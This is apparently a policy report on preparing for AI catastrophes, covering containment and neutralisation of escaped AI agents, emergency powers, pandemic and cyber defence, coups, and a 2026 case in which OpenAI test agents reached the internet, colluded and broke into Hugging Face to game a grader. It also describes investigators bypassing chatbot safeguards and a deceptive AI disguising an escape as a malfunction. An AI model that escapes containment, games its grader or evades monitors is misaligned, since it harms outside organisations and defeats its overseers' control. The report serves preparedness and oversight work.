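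The draft divides the work among CISA, the Justice Department and FBI, the Director of National Intelligence and the affected company, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. The draft covers incidents at level two and above. CISA stresses that it is a flexible structure for cooperation, not a step-by-step manual. On Friday night, the developer could learn from it which agencies to expect, but not whom to ask for an order to disconnect the rented servers.

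### Containment

The developer can contain whatever runs on its own machines. The ten practices include ways to terminate an agent rapidly, shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials that an agent has accessed. Agents act through many connected services at once, so participants in the NIST workshop doubted that isolating one computer would be enough. They proposed containing an agent through its permissions, by cancelling every password and access right it holds, wherever it is running.

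The copies on rented servers are harder to reach, because the cloud companies have to act and one of them is under another country's law. If the companies fail or refuse, only a government can go further. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate globally: data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. Containment means denying the system enough of this infrastructure that it can no longer operate freely, even if copies survive.

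How to do so depends on the type of incident. In an *adversarial* incident the AI system is trying to undermine human control and adapts to what responders do, so Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of escalating measures. An *accidental* incident comes from the way systems interact, for example when many AI agents compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. Breaking the connection between them should end it, so Gruetzemacher recommends *circuit-breakers*, automatic cut-offs that operators install in advance and can reset quickly. Each has three classes of severity:

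| Class | Adversarial: escalation | Accidental: circuit-breakers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI systems against the rogue one | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points at which a person must approve |
| 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying access to computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on computing |
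| 2 | Shutting down power and production, accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

According to Gruetzemacher, operators can install circuit-breakers now with relatively little political difficulty, while preparations for escalation need national-security-level authorisation. That seems right for a kill switch in a data centre but is much less convincing for the rest of the right-hand column, since a regulator who wants the power to split a national network will face many of the same objections whatever caused the incident.

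Responders may also struggle to tell adversarial incidents from accidental ones, because they have to decide early, when they know least, and a deceptive AI system might make an escape look like a malfunction. Responders who were fooled might trip a circuit-breaker, see the activity stop and reset the breaker while copies of the system were still waiting elsewhere. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two types can overlap. It would be safer to treat an incident as adversarial until investigators have ruled that out, at least for small measures such as isolating a few servers, which would do little harm if the incident proved accidental.

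Somani and colleagues are less sure than Gruetzemacher that the tools exist. They consider firewalls, malware detection and similar safeguards essential but possibly insufficient, and call for more research on containment. Gruetzemacher sets aside the geopolitics but concedes that governments facing a global incident would have to coordinate or violate each other's sovereignty. In the Friday-night example, this problem arises with the second cloud company, well before anyone considers shutting down a power grid.

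### Neutralisation

Containment restricts the agent without eliminating it. If cloud companies restored service while a copy survived, they would face the same threat again, so Gruetzemacher wants responders to eliminate the threat before they relax any measure. In an accidental incident, this may require little more than disabling the mechanism the agents used to coordinate. An adversarial system could be harder to eliminate because it might leave dormant copies on many devices or persuade somebody to help it.

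The developer's investigators would do most of the work. Under the ten practices, they should preserve the model's parameters, the intermediate versions from training and time-stamped logs, including records of any actions that the safeguards blocked. They should also look for backdoors and hidden communication channels, and check whether similar agents took part. They should verify key facts with people and with models from a different family, because a model from the same family might share the faults that caused the incident.

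Investigators need a copy of the escaped agent to learn how it got out, but someone has to guard every copy they keep. Even with a copy, they may not be able to reproduce the escape, since an AI system can respond differently to the same conditions. The records can also contain customers' private information, which is a reason to delete them early.

The largest gap is that neither the ten practices nor Gruetzemacher's framework gives officials a standard for how much searching is enough to justify turning a network back on. Even if the developer shows that it has deleted every copy it found, it cannot easily show that no others exist. If people are dying because of the shutdown, officials will be under great pressure to accept a weak assurance.

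### Recovery

For the developer, recovery means restarting safely. Under the ten practices, it should rebuild from versions it has verified, fix or report the flaws the agent exploited, and test every monitor and shutdown mechanism before work resumes. It should also check that the new controls would have caught the escape, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them. Someone then has to record the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

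The practices also include a warning about incidents during training, when a model is still learning from the results of its actions. A careless fix could reward the behaviour that caused the incident or teach the model to hide that behaviour, for example if training penalised only the attempts that monitors caught.

Recovery for society is a larger problem, and the containment measures may have caused part of the damage. The Greek report cites a 2018 warning from a US government advisory council that the collapse of a large part of the power grid could disrupt water, telecommunications, transport, banking, fuel and health care. A government that deliberately shut down the grid, as Gruetzemacher's class 2 allows, would have to expect the same disruptions.

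Gruetzemacher therefore recommends investing in food supplies, medicine supplies and backup power, and gives two reasons besides speeding up recovery. The first is that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect it to do manageable harm. This seems to me the best argument in the framework, because a plan gains nothing from a shutdown that no minister would dare to order. The second is deterrence, since an AI system considering a takeover would be less sure of success. This is more speculative, because it assumes that the system weighs its chances, and such a system might wait until they improved. The supplies and backup power would also help in pandemics and ordinary cyberattacks, so the money would not be wasted if the feared AI incident never came.

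### How ready are governments?

Much of the American guidance is still to come. NIST's Internal Report 8621, which summarises the May workshop, sets out plans to revise the agency's main guide to computer security incidents. According to MeriTalk, one part would cover cyberattacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the workshop, traces this work to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the government to build AI into existing incident response plans. NIST's plans have no deadlines. Workshop participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures could develop faster than people can respond, and NIST acknowledges in the report that the usual sequence of steps "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply it to AI.

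The ten practices are the most concrete result so far. ExecutiveGov notes that they draw on existing guidance for computer incidents and on the experience of NIST's AI centre in testing frontier models. They are voluntary, but the lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If courts use them that way, practices written for preparedness will also put pressure on developers to be more careful.

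China has added AI to its existing national emergency system. Under its Emergency Response Law, officials work in four phases: they prevent and prepare for emergencies, watch for early signs, respond and rescue people, and rebuild. The national emergency plan of February 2025 put AI security on a list for monitoring and prevention alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

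On paper this is tidier than the American arrangement, since an official who has handled an earthquake already knows the phases. Zhang and colleagues still consider China's preparedness for AI catastrophes underdeveloped. They find that current rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that the technical side of the four phases needs much more work. They propose requiring safety frameworks from developers, which they compare to building codes that prevent fires rather than to fire escapes. What they call "emergency preparedness" is therefore largely about precautions by developers, which a foundation that read only the title could easily miss when deciding what to fund.

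Less of this literature covers British readiness. Gruetzemacher lists a 2026 study of gaps in how the UK government handles loss-of-control risks, by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

### Exchanging plans before an incident

Even good plans can conflict. The developer's plan might rely on a cloud company to disconnect the agent within minutes, while the cloud company's plan requires a court order first. A hospital's plan might rely on the same cloud company staying online. Organisations could find such conflicts by exchanging plans in advance.

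NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another set of workshop slides, distinguishes formally reporting an incident to an authority from the ongoing sharing of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Sharing plans would be part of the latter. Workshop participants also wanted contracts to specify vendors' responsibilities and when they must notify customers of incidents, which would make some of this sharing binding.

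The exchange might also help with money, because organisations have a reason to spend too little on readiness when others share the benefit. For example, suppose five cloud companies could each pay $3 million for a fast shut-off procedure. Each procedure is worth $2 million to each of the five, including the company that pays for it, because it keeps rogue agents from spreading between them. If all five pay, each spends $3 million and gains $10 million. But a company's own procedure brings it only $2 million of that gain, so it does better by leaving the work to the others, and if all five reason this way, no procedure gets built.

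The companies would need a binding agreement, a subsidy or a legal requirement to solve that problem. Exchanging plans could at most help them check that everyone was complying, because a company that learned the other four had paid would still save $1 million by not paying.

Exchanging plans would do more if the procedures worked only together. Suppose an agent can escape through any company that lacks a fast shut-off, so the five procedures are worth $10 million to each company if all five exist and nothing otherwise. A company that doubts the others will not pay, because it expects to waste its $3 million. If it sees credible plans from the other four, it will pay, because it then expects to get $10 million in value for its $3 million. So a funder should expect more from an exchange where one weak participant can make the whole response fail, and less where each participant can benefit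 from the others' procedures without paying for its own.

The need for secrecy limits both uses, because a criminal or an AI system that found a detailed response plan could use it to avoid the response. Companies could share the parts that others depend on, such as response times and phone numbers, and keep their detection methods secret.

### Emergency powers

Some containment measures require a government to give private companies orders at short notice, and such powers invite abuse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised this objection in October 2026, worrying that talk of AI catastrophe will lead governors and federal officials to claim emergency powers before there is any emergency. Many US state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Once a governor declares a disaster, many of these laws let them suspend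 regulations, restrict movement and take over private property.

Cato's evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergency declarations indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and Kentucky, Ohio and other states passed their own limits. These changes came after governors had used the powers, which in Cato's view made the reforms needlessly partisan.

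Cato proposes setting the limits in advance. A declaration should rest on objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved, and a developer's internal warning should not be enough without outside scrutiny. The declaration should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days. Even if approved, it should expire after a fixed time, and each renewal should require a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures should also specify which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

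Cato answers the objection that emergencies require speed by arguing that none of these limits would stop a governor from acting in the first hours. That is true of the time limits but doubtful for the independent finding, which has to come before the declaration, when the developer may be the only one with any evidence. The ban on commandeering property could also rule out Gruetzemacher's class 1 measures, if denying an AI system computing power means taking control of somebody's data centre.

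Both difficulties look solvable in advance. A legislature could name the technical body now and require developers to give it access to their logs during an incident. Instead of a general power over property, it could create a narrow one, such as the power to order specified machines disconnected for 72 hours, with compensation for the owner. A $10 million grant could easily pay for drafting such a law, and an official with a clear, limited power may act sooner than one who expects years of lawsuits. The objection is therefore a better reason to do the legal work early than to avoid planning, since a government without a plan would probably fall back on the broad powers that Cato fears.

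### Do plans work?

There is very little direct evidence on how well preparedness works for AI incidents. CISA held its first exercise on AI incidents with private companies in 2024. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes it as a four-hour discussion of a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, in which participants looked for ways to share information and work together. An exercise like this is worthwhile because it can reveal that two agencies each expected the other to take charge. Since nobody has to shut anything down, it can't show that they would contain a real incident.

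Experience in other fields gives some reason to think automatic measures can work. Gruetzemacher compares circuit-breakers to emergency shutdowns in nuclear reactors and trading halts on stock exchanges. American exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, each time after the S&P 500 had fallen by 7%, and reopened 15 minutes later. The halts started when they should have and ended safely, but it is harder to establish whether such halts calm a market. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had closed the markets early on two days and critics blamed it for making investors rush to sell before the next halt.

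Both kinds of breaker also rely on an agreed indicator, a share index or a reactor's temperature, to determine when to act. No comparable indicator exists for an AI system that is slipping out of control. The comparison supports simple cut-offs tied to something measurable, such as an agent's spending or the number of servers it has rented. It gives almost no support to the escalating measures for adversarial incidents, where the opponent can learn what triggers a response.

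Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. A developer and its cloud companies could release a harmless test agent without warning the staff on duty, then record how long the staff took to notice it, cancel its access and find every copy. Repeating the drill after six months would show whether the plan had shortened those times. A foundation could make such drills a condition of its grant and use the results to make a first estimate of how often a response would fail, at least against an agent that isn't trying to hide.

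## Which AI catastrophes can preparedness limit?

Preparation helps most when responders are warned while the harm is still small, defenders can improve as fast as attackers, and people can undo the damage. AI hazards differ so much in these respects that the foundation's $10 million might buy useful protection against a pandemic but almost none against a coup.

### Biological misuse

Suppose someone uses an AI system to help make a new virus and infects ten people in a city. Each infected person infects three others, and the number of infections doubles every three days. After a month about 10,000 people have caught the virus, and after two months about 10 million. Even at that speed, responders have weeks to act, and several kinds of preparation would help even if nobody had seen the virus before.

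Wastewater sequencing, in which laboratories read the genetic material in sewage, can provide the warning. A standard test detects one known virus, while broad sequencing reads fragments of everything present, so analysts can search for any sequence that is spreading quickly or looks engineered. If they notice the outbreak when one person in 1,000 is infected rather than one in 100, they gain about ten days, the time it takes infections to double a little over three times. Very small outbreaks are harder to detect because a few fragments of the virus are mixed with billions from harmless bacteria.

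Protective equipment and air cleaning slow the spread of airborne viruses. A close-fitting respirator filters out particles no matter which virus they carry. Ventilation and filters remove them from a room, and germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates viruses in the air. An attacker might design a virus that escapes existing vaccines, but would find it much harder to design one that passes through a good filter.

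These measures work best together. If respirators halve transmission, each case leads to 1.5 others instead of 3. If cleaner air cuts transmission by 40%, each case leads to 1.8. The outbreak keeps growing with either measure alone, but with both, each case leads to 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. Adding the second measure can therefore help more than adding the first, unlike in the two-hazard example, where preparedness and pressure each helped less when the other was in place.

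Fast vaccines can then protect people for longer. Makers of mRNA vaccines can keep most of their production process and change only the genetic sequence that the vaccine carries. In 2020, Britain and the United States first authorised vaccines against the new coronavirus eleven months after its genome was published. CEPI, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut that to 100 days.

In the example, cases could double 33 times in 100 days, more than enough to infect everyone on Earth. Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late unless something else slowed the spread. Suppose respirators and cleaner air limited the spread to an average of 1.2 new infections per case, with five days between rounds of infection. The original ten cases would then grow to fewer than 400 new cases per round by the time the vaccine arrived.

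Defenders can also act before anyone releases a virus. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a biological attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. Besides screening orders for synthetic DNA, they suggest tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI, which would expose gaps in the defences.

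Most of this requires no cooperation from AI companies, and it would also help against natural pandemics. But it might not contain an attack that used several viruses at once, or a virus that spread silently, as HIV did for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. Air filters do nothing against a disease that spreads through food or sex. And $10 million would not clean the air in one large city's buildings, so the foundation would do better to pay for trials, technical standards or efforts to persuade a government to fund the rest.

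### The GAO's test of four chatbots

The most recent official test of AI-assisted terrorism involved bombs and electrical substations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for the US Congress, published the results on 18 November 2026. Its investigators had posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they randomly assigned two platforms to a mass-casualty bombing and two to an attack on the grid. Safeguards on all four blocked some requests, but the investigators bypassed them and got usable information from each platform in under 12 hours. They combined this information with outside sources and their own experience to write attack plans, which GAO judged largely viable.

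In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), Kevin Walsh, the agency's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, says a bomb squad commander confirmed the device would detonate. The plans also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps, overlooked barriers and an attack date that matched no scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

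It is less clear how much the chatbots added. According to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), GAO found nothing novel in the details but said that AI had cut weeks or months of planning to hours. When Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had any advantage over an ordinary web search, GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work. The time saving is therefore GAO's judgement rather than a measurement. Four trials are also too few to show how often safeguards fail, and the models have changed since the spring. OpenAI says that it replayed the requests with its newer GPT-6 Astra and that this model generally refused more of them, but GAO did not verify this.

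Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) argues that the defences between a plan and an attack matter most, and that most of them are unfinished. Faster planning gives police less time to notice an attacker, but the attacker still has to get materials, build a device and move it. Walsh similarly notes that a chatbot can't go to the store for anyone, although he expects AI agents to take over more of the work. The physical steps are therefore still a good place to stop an attack.

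Carey (2026), in *GAO*, an article for firefighters and ambulance crews, uses the findings to consider what they should train for. Crews treat the same injuries whoever planned the bombing, so AI matters to them mainly if it makes attacks more frequent. Many cities would cope with one bombing by borrowing ambulances and hospital beds from their neighbours, but that fails if attackers strike the neighbours on the same morning. Neither of GAO's scenarios would be an AI catastrophe by itself, so exercises with several simultaneous attacks would be the most relevant to preparing for one.

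People pressing developers to be more careful can also use the results. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Walsh calls them evidence that the companies do not fully control their products. Maggie Hassan, the senator who requested the test, plans hearings and wants stronger safeguards before companies release models.

### Cyber misuse and the adaptation buffer

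Cyberattacks spread faster than biological viruses, so defenders have to do more of their work before an attack begins. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposed the idea of an adaptation buffer for this kind of problem in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that governments cannot keep a new capability scarce for long, because the cost of matching it keeps falling, and that they should use the buffer, the time before the capability spreads, to build defences.

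The buffer between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability protects people fully only if it gives them enough time to prepare. Suppose a hacking capability becomes widely available nine months after it first appears. The developer takes two months to recognise it and warn hospitals, which then need twelve months to replace their vulnerable equipment. The hospitals will be exposed for five months. Either strategy could reduce that exposure. Preparedness could shorten the twelve months, for example by paying for the new equipment in advance. Pressure could shorten the two months by getting the developer to test sooner, or lengthen the nine by getting it to guard the model against theft.

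One example comes from encryption. Large quantum computers, which do not exist yet, could break much of the encryption in use today, so the US standards agency NIST has issued replacements. These include ML-KEM, which helps two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which creates digital signatures. Both rely on problems about *lattices*, grids of points in many dimensions, that researchers believe even quantum computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In November 2026, Anthropic used an unreleased Claude model to find a faster quantum method for solving some of these problems.

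The sequence of events below comes from a July post by Anthropic, Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026), and The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic privately sends the designers of HAWK, a signature scheme under review by NIST, an attack on it |
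| July | Anthropic publishes the attack; the designers later withdraw HAWK |
| 16 November | Anthropic shares its lattice results with several cryptographers |
| 26 November | *Nature* publishes a story speculating about a major cryptographic breakthrough |
| 29 November | An Anthropic engineer links to the website of a new Cryptography Incident Review Group, and rumours spread |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes four papers, and the group publishes its assessment |

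The Cryptography Incident Review Group consists of 21 academic and industry researchers who serve in a personal capacity. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the NIST standards.

Their explanation depends on how the computation needed for an attack grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Researchers had expected it to grow roughly exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. With the new method, it grows more like *n* raised to the power of log *n* for some lattice problems. When *n* doubles from 256 to 512, 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², while *n* to the power of log₂ *n* rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. For very large *n*, the new method therefore needs far less computation.

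Those figures illustrate the growth but leave out large extra terms in the actual amount of computation. The group estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more components, so the attack's main advantage does not help against them. Still, the group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will threaten the standards.

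The buffer worked well for HAWK because NIST was still reviewing the scheme, so its designers could withdraw it before it became a standard. The November results are a more worrying test because fourteen days of private notice gave the cryptographers time to assess the attack, but nobody could have replaced the standards that quickly.

MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives the US government's deadlines for moving to post-quantum encryption. By the end of 2030, agencies must change how their most important systems establish keys, and by the end of 2031, how those systems create signatures. Other systems have until 2035. Suppose Anthropic had found a practical attack that needed only ordinary computers, and freely available models could repeat the work a year later. That would still be three years before the first deadline. Agencies could move faster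 in an emergency, but probably not three years faster.

The review group therefore recommends *agile* systems, in which engineers can replace one encryption scheme without rebuilding the rest of the system. It also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and asks NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they are less efficient. These measures are pure preparedness, since they help no matter which scheme fails or who breaks it.

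Publishing an attack can also end the buffer early. A criminal needs a powerful model to discover a new attack, but may need only an ordinary computer to use a published one. So a developer that finds a practical attack has to warn defenders privately, and the time they have before it becomes public matters more than the lag between models.

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asks in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" during that period and left people like him to reassure the public. False alarms can do harm because an organisation that abandoned the new standards in a panic would keep using older encryption, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. A better-prepared review group might have published a short holding statement when the rumours began.

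Cyber damage also varies in how easily people can undo it. A hospital with good backups can restore its records after an attack. But attackers can copy encrypted messages now and read them years later, once they can break the encryption. Upgrading the encryption after the messages have been copied won't protect those copies.

An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* says attackers usually target flaws in how programmers have implemented cryptography rather than the mathematics behind it. Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about defence against ordinary software flaws. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems.

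That history is encouraging for large software companies, but less so for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect to be at real risk. Finding a flaw is only useful to a hospital if someone there can fix it. There are some signs that attacks are increasing. UA.News' *Anthropic reports theoretical weaknesses in two US crypto standards* (2026) relays a Reuters survey of 16 companies, some of which reported 30% to 100% more breaches in October than in earlier periods. The companies used different baselines, and the figures do not show that AI caused the increase. But if attacks are increasing, a grant that helps poorly defended organisations install fixes quickly looks more useful than one that finds more flaws.

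### Loss of control

Warning is less reliable for an escaped AI system than for a pandemic, because the system may hide and, unlike a virus, can change its plans when responders act.

Michael Vermeer examined the worst version of this problem for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes that a hostile system has already spread around the world and considers three ways to fight it:

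- Governments could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics and power grids. They would need many explosions to cover the world, would destroy infrastructure that people need to survive, and could start a nuclear war.
- They could shut down the internet to stop copies of the system from communicating. Its engineers designed it to keep working when parts fail, and a great many separate operators would have to cooperate. Copies could also go on running on machines that were cut off.
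- They could release specialised software to hunt down the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. That software would have to be very capable to succeed, and might itself escape control.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work. The study is strong evidence against relying on a last-minute response to a system that has spread everywhere. It is much less informative about an agent on a few rented servers, which a cloud company could still switch off.

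David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, goes further, arguing that preventing human extinction should come first because other kinds of resilience would be meaningless if everyone died. Asked in a January 2026 survey how societies could become more resilient to AI, he objected that the question assumed humans would still exist (Krueger 2026). He expects AI systems to surpass human intelligence across the board within roughly five years unless the world changes course, and thinks human extinction could be more likely than not. It might come quickly, through a rogue AI system, or gradually, as people lost influence over a world that AI systems increasingly ran. To prevent it, he wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

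Krueger is right that stored food would be useless if humans went extinct, but so would any other safety measure that had failed, including a campaign for a ban. A funder needs to know whether preparation would make extinction less likely. Krueger accepts that measures other than a ban may reduce the risk, although he doesn't think they could reduce it to an acceptable level. That is a reason to put a ban first, but it doesn't show that resilience is worthless unless we also assume that no response could ever stop the systems he fears.

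This extra premise is doubtful for early or weak systems. The first AI system to escape might need expensive servers, make obvious mistakes or depend on a single stolen account. Companies are likely to build many such systems before they build one that nobody could stop. If one dangerous escape in five involved a stoppable system, perfect preparation could prevent at most a fifth of the resulting catastrophes. That would be a serious reduction, but the real benefit would be smaller because plans fail and some of the weaker systems would not have caused a catastrophe.

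Even someone who shares most of Krueger's fears may therefore find preparation worth funding if it focuses on the first hours after an AI escapes. Preparation offers less against the gradual version, which has no distinct starting point.

Krueger's standard would also rule out much of the pressure strategy, since a campaign that gets three companies to test for longer achieves far less than an international ban would. If only measures that make the risk acceptable are worth funding, the foundation should reject both applicants and look for a group that campaigns for a treaty.

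### Seizure of power

AI could also help a few people take control of a country. Coup leaders have usually needed thousands of soldiers and officials to obey them, and some coups have failed because too many refused. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems could remove this obstacle by doing the work of those soldiers and officials. They worry about systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems that have been given secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful models.

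Most response plans assume that the government wants to stop the catastrophe, which is not true if the president is planning a coup. Such a president could use a tested procedure for disconnecting networks and taking over data centres. Myanmar's army restricted internet access on the morning it seized power in 2021. Better preparation for a rogue AI system could therefore make a coup easier, especially if one office controls all the emergency measures.

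There would also be little warning of a coup. The plotters might control the agencies that are supposed to detect them, and a hidden loyalty in a model could stay inactive until the day of the coup. The usual ways of reversing a coup, such as strikes and mutinies, work because rulers need people's labour. They could fail against a ruler with enough capable AI systems to replace that labour.

Some preparation would still help if it divided power instead of concentrating it. A legislature could require two independent bodies to approve any long network shutdown. Courts and opposition parties could keep communications that the government does not control, and armies could refuse to give a single commander control of military AI systems. These measures are very different from the spare capacity and rapid shutdown powers that suit other hazards. A plan that improves the response to a cyberattack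 by giving one minister more power may make the country less safe overall. Checking models for secret loyalties requires access to the developer, which an outside funder would often have to get through pressure.

### Is there enough time to adapt?

These assessments reflect a broader dispute over whether societies can build defences as fast as AI improves. Kapoor and Narayanan would prioritise resilience. They oppose "extraordinary" government action, meaning measures that restrict people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden companies rather than the criminals who misuse their products, or bypass normal democratic procedures. They think a measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

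Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Controls on those weapons have been costly but somewhat enforceable, because anyone who builds a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, governments would have to control open-weight models and perhaps access to commercial ones. Even then, a cheaper training method could defeat the controls. They would rather spread defences across society, so that one failure does less damage.

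Their position is compatible with a good deal of pressure on developers. They support transparency and auditing requirements, and think that testing models before release could give defenders more time if done well. They object mainly to governments deciding which models companies may release. A group that publicises broken safety promises could agree with almost all of this position.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster change. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group says it expects AI systems to start improving themselves in a loop within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to overturn most assumptions about what AI cannot do. It does not expect a sudden jump, but thinks continuous progress could still become too fast for anyone to keep up with. The piece responds to an earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, so it does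 not directly address their newer case for resilience.

AI Futures also rejects the idea that slow adoption will limit the effects. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that hospitals and courts are cautious about AI. AI Futures replies that the most aggressive users set the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI companies are the most important users in its scenario because they can use each new model to build the next one.

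Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience depends on defenders finishing their work before dangerous capabilities spread. Their own evidence casts doubt on this. If restrictions delay that spread by only a few months, defenders have just those months plus whatever time they used beforehand. They also say that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government is bad at. They can fairly answer that a government that neglects its defences will be in even more trouble when its restrictions fail. That is why resilience is necessary, but the defences may still not be ready in time.

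Fast AI progress weakens the case for relying on resilience only if it helps attackers, or AI systems outside human control, more than it helps defenders. If individual doctors can start using a new model without waiting for their hospital, some security staff could do the same with a model that fixes software, and fast adoption would then strengthen the defence too. The AI Futures argument is stronger where defenders must change laws or physical equipment, or where the most capable system is itself the threat.

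The two sides disagree most about loss of control, which the essay on resilience barely discusses. For misuse, a funder can partly avoid the dispute by choosing defences that remain useful if AI improves faster than expected. For example, an air filter installed this year should still remove viruses after AI research has sped up tenfold, whereas a list of this year's software flaws may be obsolete within months.

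## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about care and readiness?

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several outside organisations, although nobody had told them to. None of the break-ins was a catastrophe, but they are some of the best evidence of how careful developers are in practice and how well others respond when an agent gains access it shouldn't have.

### The Hugging Face breach

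The largest incident hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The other, which was responsible for most of the attack, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and did not plan to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, without internet access. It had also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

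The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. Around this time an OpenAI team notices such access, and sees an agent using an improvised message board |
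| 27 June | A security alarm goes off. Staff trace it to ExploitGym agents but decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an internal server crashes, staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of it. They take it offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, whose security team cuts off their access on the 13th |
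| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose AI carried it out |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alarm about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop ExploitGym |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |
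| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The attack took place over a weekend. Less than 13 hours after the agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face machine, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study why the agents had done this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they believed that an automated grader would read their records and reject any answer they had not obtained legitimately. They attacked Hugging Face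 mainly to learn how that grader worked, although as far as the researchers know, OpenAI never built such a check.

OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. If that was their only goal, a developer could remove the reason to cheat by keeping the answers off the internet. If the researchers are right, that would not have helped much, because the agents already had a way to produce the answers.

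### Which precautions were missing?

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) mainly reports that OpenAI missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on others. The company's staff could have made the breach less likely in at least four ways, all using methods it already had.

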